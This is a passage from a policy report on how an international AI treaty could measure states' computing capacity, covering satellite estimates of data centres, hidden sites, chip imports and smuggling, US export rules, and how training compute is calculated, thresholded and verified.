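Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a data centre from news or company announcements and then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish it from a warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the site can remove. Since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, this gives the power available for computing equipment. Dividing that power by the amount needed for each chip and its share of the server gives the number of chips. For instance, if each chip uses 1 kW and the other equipment raises the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74, a value Epoch AI uses for many servers, a site with 100 MW for computing equipment would hold about 57,000 chips.

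Data centres normally need air quality permits because their diesel backup generators pollute, and these permits show how many generators a site has and how powerful they are. Company documents sometimes reveal the type of chip. Otherwise, analysts infer it from which chips the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. On that error alone, a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents could hold from about 71,000 to 140,000. Across dozens of sites, some errors would cancel out, but a state near the trigger may have only one or two large sites. Larger mistakes also happen. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated its power as 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

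This method can produce an estimate without the owner's help, as it did for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 170 MW for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. To judge which buildings were running, the analysts relied partly on the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images and, in one case, on parked cars. They could not see how full the buildings were, so they assumed that 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were in use, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. With a trigger at 100,000, the assumed rate would determine whether this site alone moved its host state up a tier.

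Power is a poor guide to computing capacity unless the type of chip is known. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that Epoch AI lists as the largest in the world, gets about 1,180.

The images do give early warning. Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, 20 months before the first building started running. The site then grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, so a state's annual reports could be well out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a state's stock grew at that pace, a year-old count would be less than a third of the true figure.

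### How small can an undeclared site be?

A state might leave some sites out of its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how easily others could find undeclared sites of four sizes by the cooling equipment visible from outside and the electricity each site draws.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Heavy industry or a large cryptocurrency mine |
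| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A factory, cryptocurrency mine or large hospital |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any mid-size commercial building |

A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that it could be done. The main sign of a site with 10,000 is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres but need equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Electricity records are weaker evidence at this size, because between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and some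 factories have a similar steady load.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't show this mismatch, because cooling towers are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. It uses air-cooled chillers, as many ordinary buildings do. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Its power use doesn't stand out either, since millions of businesses run refrigeration or operate around the clock.

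Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They acknowledge that this limit rests on a single open-source analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier on known data centres. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be about a third of the stated one. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers using public sources.

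The limit could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A government could also keep a hidden site out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

These limits matter more for a low trigger than for a high one. A state could appear to be below a trigger of 20,000 H100-equivalents by hiding two or three medium-sized sites, but it would need at least ten of the largest sites to hide a million. It could also spread 100,000 across a hundred sites of 1,000 each, none of which would stand out from above, though each extra site would add staff who might reveal the secret.

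Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. New chips could instead prove roughly where they are by exchanging signals with servers at known locations, because the response time depends on distance. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would search for hidden sites mainly to find chips sold before the treaty. The first declaration would then be the most important one to check, and import records could help with this.

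### Chips that the definition leaves out

Even a perfect count depends on which chips the treaty covers. Companies can get around a single rule for assigning chips to states by placing or renting chips abroad, so the treaty could use the highest of a state's three totals, which would be 200,000 in the earlier example. This would make the upper tier harder to avoid, but it would also bring in states that mainly host other countries' chips.

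Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and Epoch AI leaves gaming chips out of its sales estimates, although some people use them for AI. Including them, however, would overstate a country's capacity for large training runs. If a gaming card had a tenth of an H100's speed, a country with 10 million of them would have a million H100-equivalents, but they would be scattered across homes and internet cafés and nearly useless for such a run. Excluding them is sensible as long as training across many scattered machines remains inefficient, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become easier.

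A count also needs a rule for when to stop counting old chips. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip lasts three to six years. The choice within that range matters little for a state whose purchases triple every year, because chips more than three years old would be less than 4% of everything it had bought. But it could decide the tier of a state that had stopped buying. A state that bought 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2023 and none since would be counted as having 100,000 at the start of 2027 if the treaty assumed a six-year life, but none if it assumed three years.

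Idle chips should count, because a state can switch them on. Excluding them would also let a government shut down some of its chips before an inspection and restart them afterwards. Some idleness is normal, though. According to Epoch AI, data centres' average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Chips may also take weeks or months to start working after delivery, so a count based on sales would include some that are not yet running.

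### What the stock shows about risk

A state's stock of chips limits how much training it could do on its own hardware. If 100,000 H100-equivalents ran for 90 days at half their 16-bit peak speed, they would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 19 times as many as GPT-4's training took. Reaching the limit would require using every chip in the state to train one model, which is unlikely when competing companies own the chips and keep them in separate buildings, unless the government takes them over.

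Owners use their chips for many things. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its capacity among its AI laboratory, other internal uses such as advertising and search, and cloud customers. Meta uses much of its capacity to recommend posts and advertisements. According to Epoch AI, even OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 capacity for research and training, and the rest to serve its users.

A chip count would therefore produce false alarms among states that host large commercial data centres. A low count is better evidence of safety than a high count is of danger, provided the count includes chips rented abroad. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need much more access than they need to count them. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate task and suggest, for example, that data centres keep records of every job and that inspectors rerun some of the jobs. They doubt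 that inspectors could tell from power use alone what a chip is working on.

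## What do chip imports show, and what do they miss?

Imports are a flow, and only one of the things that change a state's chip stock. If a treaty counts chips by territory, next year's stock is

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ − *R*ₜ + *M*ₜ + *P*ₜ − *X*ₜ + *U*ₜ

where *C*ₜ is this year's stock, *R*ₜ the capacity retired during the year, *M*ₜ recorded imports, *P*ₜ domestic production and *X*ₜ recorded exports. *U*ₜ is the net inflow from unrecorded trade, which is negative if smugglers take out more than they bring in. Here are two invented states with equal imports, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

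| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Retirements | −10 | −30 |
| Recorded imports | +50 | +50 |
| Domestic production | +80 | 0 |
| Recorded exports | 0 | −40 |
| Unrecorded trade | +20 | −10 |
| Stock a year later | 240 | 70 |

An import trigger would treat A and B alike, although A ends the year with more than three times B's stock. Errors also build up. If inspectors miss 20,000 H100-equivalents every year and chips last five years, their estimate of the stock will eventually be 100,000 too low.

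### Customs, licences, sales and serial numbers

Customs offices sort goods by internationally shared codes that identify the type of product but not its computing speed, so a server full of AI chips has the same code as many ordinary servers. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Office computers can hardly explain such a jump, but the figures do not show whether the machines were for Malaysian data centres or on their way to China. Customs records are still useful for broad comparisons, and Epoch AI has used them since October 2026 to estimate each country's share of chip imports.

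Export licences are more informative, because the application gives the type of chip, the quantity and the buyer before anything ships. But they exist only where the exporter's government requires them, and some approved orders never ship.

Manufacturers know exactly how many chips they sold but not always where the chips went. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore but have the goods sent elsewhere.

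A treaty could instead track each chip from the factory. Belfield proposes starting with a registry of unique chip identities, then adding random audits and records of every transfer. This is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000 because one company makes them all. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100, which is what one company with 90% of the market contributes. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 companies of equal size.

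The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring memory and processor production and every later step up to server assembly. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run, and the chips' large memory makes them easy to tell from phone chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working even if dangerous training needs far fewer chips, because inspectors follow each chip individually. But thefts in transit would then matter more, and secret factories would become feasible if simpler chips were good enough. Tracking would also have to cover China's separate supply chain, and that requires China's consent.

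### The American country tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, is the closest a government has come to sorting states by chip capacity. The bureau, which runs American export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence for exporting advanced AI chips to any country and divided countries into three groups. Buyers from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get almost unlimited chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow the rules. The bureau would normally refuse licences for exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country had a cap on its chip imports.

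The unit was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). Multiplying by bits settles much of the dispute over number formats, because the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and so gets the same score in both.

Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The bureau could double this for a government that gave assurances about security. The cap formally limited installed stock, but the bureau would have calculated that stock from flows. It planned to start every country at zero, add the capacity it licensed, and subtract chips that failed, were lost or changed owners. The count excluded chips that a country already had or made itself. Subtracting lost chips also created an incentive for buyers to smuggle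 chips onward and report them lost, since this would have made room for more.

The exemptions were larger than the cap:

- **Small orders.** Any buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The bureau tallied only licensed chips, so thirty such buyers could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year without using any of their country's three-year allowance.
- **Chips for manufacturing.** Companies could import chips to develop, assemble or store products, as long as they kept records of what entered and left each plant.
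- **Approved local companies.** A data-centre company that passed a security review had its own allowance in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set it to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.
- **Approved companies from allied countries.** They could put up to 7% of their total capacity in any one country outside the allied group and 25% in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.

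So three approved local companies could have imported 960,000 H100s into a country with a cap of 50,000. The cap limited buyers the bureau had not vetted, but did little to limit the country's total stock of chips.

The rule also differs from a treaty trigger, which would base a state's tier on its chips. The bureau chose the tier first, according to how far it trusted a government to prevent diversion and how closely their interests matched, and then used the tier to limit how many chips the state could have. The rule is therefore a better model for measuring capacity than for classifying states.

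*The Parting Blow* (National Law Review, 2025) reported that many American technology companies warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would harm them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries whose chip imports were capped would turn to Chinese suppliers. Foreign governments objected too. *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) lists India, Switzerland and Mexico among the capped countries. The list of allies included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although all 27 share a single market.

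The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so no country ever reached its cap (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The department complained, among other things, that the rule had relegated dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Any treaty with tiers could draw the same complaint, since states may resent the label as much as the limits.

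### The rules that replaced the tiers

The United States has not brought back country caps on chip exports. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule and restored older licence requirements for China, Russia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies operating there. The United States now classifies countries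 by naming them and buyers by where they are headquartered, without measuring how much capacity a country has.

The new rule does set a threshold for rented chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that were already renting out more than this have 90 days to get a licence. If they comply, American officials will have licence records of a trade that was almost invisible to them before.

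### Smuggling and trade through third countries

Import records miss smuggled chips, and estimates of smuggling into China are very uncertain. In an analysis published by the think tank CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of their evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have came to around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

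A later report, *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, April 2026), estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing capacity. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If these were all H100s using about 1.2 kW each, including their share of the server's power, there would be about 1.2 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range but nearly twice its median. Newer chips would provide more capacity for the same power.

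Every legal shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's customs records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared these records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because smugglers need to deceive the customs office whose export rules they are breaking but have less reason to deceive the Chinese one. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where a product originally came from, while exporting countries record its last known destination. If a Malaysian exporter knows or declares only a buyer in Hong Kong, and the server then moves on to mainland China, it appears in China's figure but not in Malaysia's.

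Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Southeast Asia is not the only route for restricted chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also traced some that Chinese universities acquired.

Even when the buyer is known, it can be hard to verify where imported chips are. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In another case, a Bangkok company reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion,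 which would need more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW. Comparing imports with the buildings available to house them is a simple test that an inspectorate could apply to every large importer.

### Chips that never cross a border

Before the American export controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI, so import records would have covered most of the country's new capacity. They no longer do, and estimates of Chinese production vary widely. American officials expected Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Huawei's reported target was 400,000.

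SemiAnalysis put the advanced capacity of SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. That is an upper limit because SMIC has other customers and each processor also needs memory and packaging. Somala and Bye (2026) give a more realistic comparison in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimating that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Huawei's output could still be large by the standards of a middle-ranking state, and an import count would miss all of the output that stays in China.

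Rented chips leave no import record in the renter's country either. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so the chips counted as imports of the host countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, traces the legality of such rentals under American rules to a 2009 opinion, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely is not an export. Only data and models need to cross the border. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the finished models home.

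ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule, which may lower the 2027 figure. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

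### An early signal that favours chipmakers

Chip imports have the shortest lag of the indicators. Customs offices publish monthly figures, and licence applications come even earlier, so an import trigger could warn the other parties while a data centre was still under construction. The trigger would need regular revision, though, because the capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a state importing 10,000 H100-equivalents a year would import 62,500 two years later just by keeping a constant share of the market. It would cross a fixed trigger of 50,000 even though its share had not grown.

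Customs data can flag suspicious trade, but the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is more than five times the low end. That range is far too wide to settle a dispute about a state near the reclassification trigger. Tracking new chips from the factory would be much more precise.

A state could also easily stay below an import threshold without falsifying anything, by renting chips abroad or spreading its purchases over several years. If importing 50,000 chips in a year triggered reclassification, a state could import 45,000 a year and have 225,000 after five years. Counting imports over the life of a chip would catch purchases spread out this way, but the treaty would then be estimating the state's stock of chips.

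Chip imports are weakest as an indicator in their closeness to risk. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing those sales in December 2025. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so by this count China's licensed imports would fit under the cap that the diffusion rule set for Switzerland. Taiwan could fill its data centres without importing any finished AI chips, while a country that assembles servers for export could cross the trigger without keeping any of them. Subtracting exports would avoid wrongly flagging the server assembler, but finding the states that import counts miss requires production figures from the states with the most reason to withhold them.

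## Can the largest training run in a state be measured and attributed?

To measure a state's largest training run, inspectors must work out how much computation went into each large model assigned to that state, as well as counting chips, and take the highest figure.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

The simplest calculation starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training computation can be estimated as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches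 the figure Meta reported.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total that Rahman (2026) lists in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* With all 671 billion, it would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times as much. If a treaty set its trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP without specifying which parameters count, states could dispute whether DeepSeek-V3 had crossed it.

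The other calculation starts from the hardware:

*C* = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. They pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and reach about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

Purchase records and logs can document the chips used and the training time, but utilisation is harder to establish. The same cluster would need 39 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its larger model, using utilisation rates measured for each training stage on a smaller one, which were as high as 85% in one stage. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half that total. Even at 100% utilisation, the total would have been 7.1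 × 10²³ FLOP, so the uncertainty made no difference under the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though it could easily decide the status of a model near that threshold.

The number format affects this total, as it does a chip count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Taken literally, that would exclude most operations in a modern training run, which use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to a shorter format.

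### The lines in draft treaties and in law

Draft treaties use two kinds of threshold. Training is banned above one and needs a licence, monitoring or other regulation above the other. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several proposals, including Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table adds Miotti's earlier draft and three laws.

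| Draft or law | Banned above (FLOP) | Regulated or monitored above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act | – | 10²⁵ |
| California | – | 10²⁶ |
| New York, from January 2027 | – | 10²⁶ |

The highest proposed threshold for banning a training run is a thousand times the lowest. The first three drafts would have prohibited GPT-4, while the other two would allow a run almost 50 times as large. Miotti was the lead author of drafts at both ends of this range, written less than two years apart. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so the thresholds mostly reflect how cautious the drafters wanted to be.

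Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for post-training, which means any training after the first long stage. This limit mainly concerns models trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. A treaty cannot stop people from using the downloadable models, but it could stop large modifications to them.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers duties such as testing and incident reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this rule as in force in September 2026. California's frontier AI law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A US federal order with a reporting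 threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

The EU classifies models, while California and New York classify developers and impose the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally identified these large developers by computation but switched to revenue in the final version, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. None of these laws classifies states, and a revenue test would not work in a treaty because a military laboratory has no revenue. A treaty could use the computation threshold instead, but one company's model would then be enough to move its country up a tier.

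### What belongs in the count

Developers build a model in several stages, and the total depends on which stages count. The figures below are invented:

| Work included | Computation (10²⁴ FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first long stage | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| An abandoned earlier version | 1.5 | 11.0 |

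Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, this model exceeds it only when the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data is all included in the total.

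Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the EU's compute threshold applies to "cumulative" computation. A recital of the AI Act says this includes computation for methods meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes reinforcement learning but apparently not generating synthetic data, which changes no parameters. Their draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each might therefore stay within the limit, although inspectors would see all of them.

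Reinforcement learning is a reason to prefer the hardware formula, which counts the operations used both to generate text and to train on it. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and is then trained on some of them, which takes about six. If it is trained on a quarter of the tokens it generates, the total is 3.5 operations per parameter for each token generated. Applying 6*ND* only to the tokens it is trained on gives 1.5, which leaves out more than half of the computation.

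The compute used to train an abandoned version should count toward the final model's total if the final model started from that version's parameters. If it didn't count, a developer could stop just below the threshold, declare the run abandoned and later resume from a saved copy. If the developer started afresh, the two are separate runs. A failed run may be as informative about a state's tier as a successful one, since it shows that the state had the chips and engineers for a run of that size, although a law about models can ignore it if nobody will ever use the result. Models that a developer keeps for itself may be just as informative. *Beyond Training* notes that the EU Act has exceptions for internal use. A treaty with such exceptions would miss a secret government model.

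### Loopholes and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the computation that counts.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training computation | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of a model below the line | None, but the extra work may not count | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
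| Reusing a trained model to teach a new one | Up to about tenfold | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the line, or lower the line tenfold for reused models |
| Adding untrained parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Halve the line or, more cautiously, cut it to a fifth |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer | About a hundredfold | Add the equivalent training computation to the count |

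The figure of 15% comes from experiments on how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. Error is roughly proportional to *C* to the power of −0.15, where *C* is the training computation, and varies by about 1% from chance alone. The smallest improvement that clearly reflects more training is therefore 2%, which requires 0.98 to the power of −1/0.15 ≈ 1.144 times the computation, an increase of 14.4%. Fine-tuning usually adds less than 1% to the computation, so the rule would spare the tens of thousands of people who adapt existing models. It would also let a model finish almost 15% above the threshold, but that matters little because the estimates can be wrong by much more.

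The fix for reused models is harder to apply. The tenfold saving is an upper estimate, based partly on experiments with agents learning specific tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure savings for a legal rule. Inspectors would also have to know which model was the teacher, and a developer might never release it. If the teacher came from another state, a treaty would need a rule on whether its computation counts for the state that reused it. Counting it makes sense in a law about models, but it could move a state into the upper tier because one of its companies fine-tuned a foreign model.

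Under the last fix, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal computation for each answer would count as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. But the owner can change the computation per answer at any time, so a state's tier could depend on a software setting. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing law with a training-compute threshold imposes duties tied to inference.

Counting all the computation spent on a model would close the fine-tuning loophole and part of the one for expanded models, and it requires only bookkeeping. The other fixes depend on estimates of how much computation a technique saves. Technical companies can dispute those estimates with a regulator, and governments facing reclassification would have even more reason to dispute them.

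### How inspectors could check a declared run

Developers often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴.

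The developers of the 33 models, or their parent companies, came from only four states: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia was included because of one model, Aramco's Metabrain, which had a low-precision training compute estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the trigger were 10²⁵, a 10% error in that estimate could have changed the country's tier.

Inspectors with access to the data centre could do much better by comparing the results of the two formulas. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, that run would take 35 days. If electricity meters show that the chips were working at the same rate for 90 days, about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain unexplained. The developer may have been serving customers or running experiments, but would have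 to show this.

Inspectors also need evidence that the declared model came from the declared run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick a few of these at random, rerun the training from each one to the next saved copy on a computer they trust, and see whether the results match. They would have to do this without exposing the developer's code and data, and they would also need tests for training data designed to fool the check.

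Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Proponents of six verification methods think any one of them could eventually be enough to verify compliance, so a state would have to defeat all six. But states could probably get around the three technical methods until those have had much more research and testing. The other three are available sooner but depend on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would give inspectors evidence to compare with the state's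 declaration even if neither side trusts the other's chips.

A declared run can be known about before it finishes. Scher and colleagues require a report before training starts, with an estimate of the total FLOP. EU law requires developers to report within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or knowing that they will. The 90-day run in the example crosses that threshold on day 29, so even a developer that had not expected this would have to report it by day 43, less than halfway through. Most would know earlier, because they reserve chips for large runs well in advance.

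### Why an undeclared run is harder to rule out

When a training run is declared, inspectors can test the declared figures. To rule out an undeclared run, they have to account for every large group of chips in the state. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and checking that there are no hidden data centres. Meters and network devices can help at known sites, where the main risk is that a developer passes off training as inference or as many small jobs.

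Hidden sites are the harder problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect their detection to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models require less computation. The difficulty depends largely on where the trigger is set. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁵ in about ten months, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. A low trigger would therefore require inspectors to find sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings.

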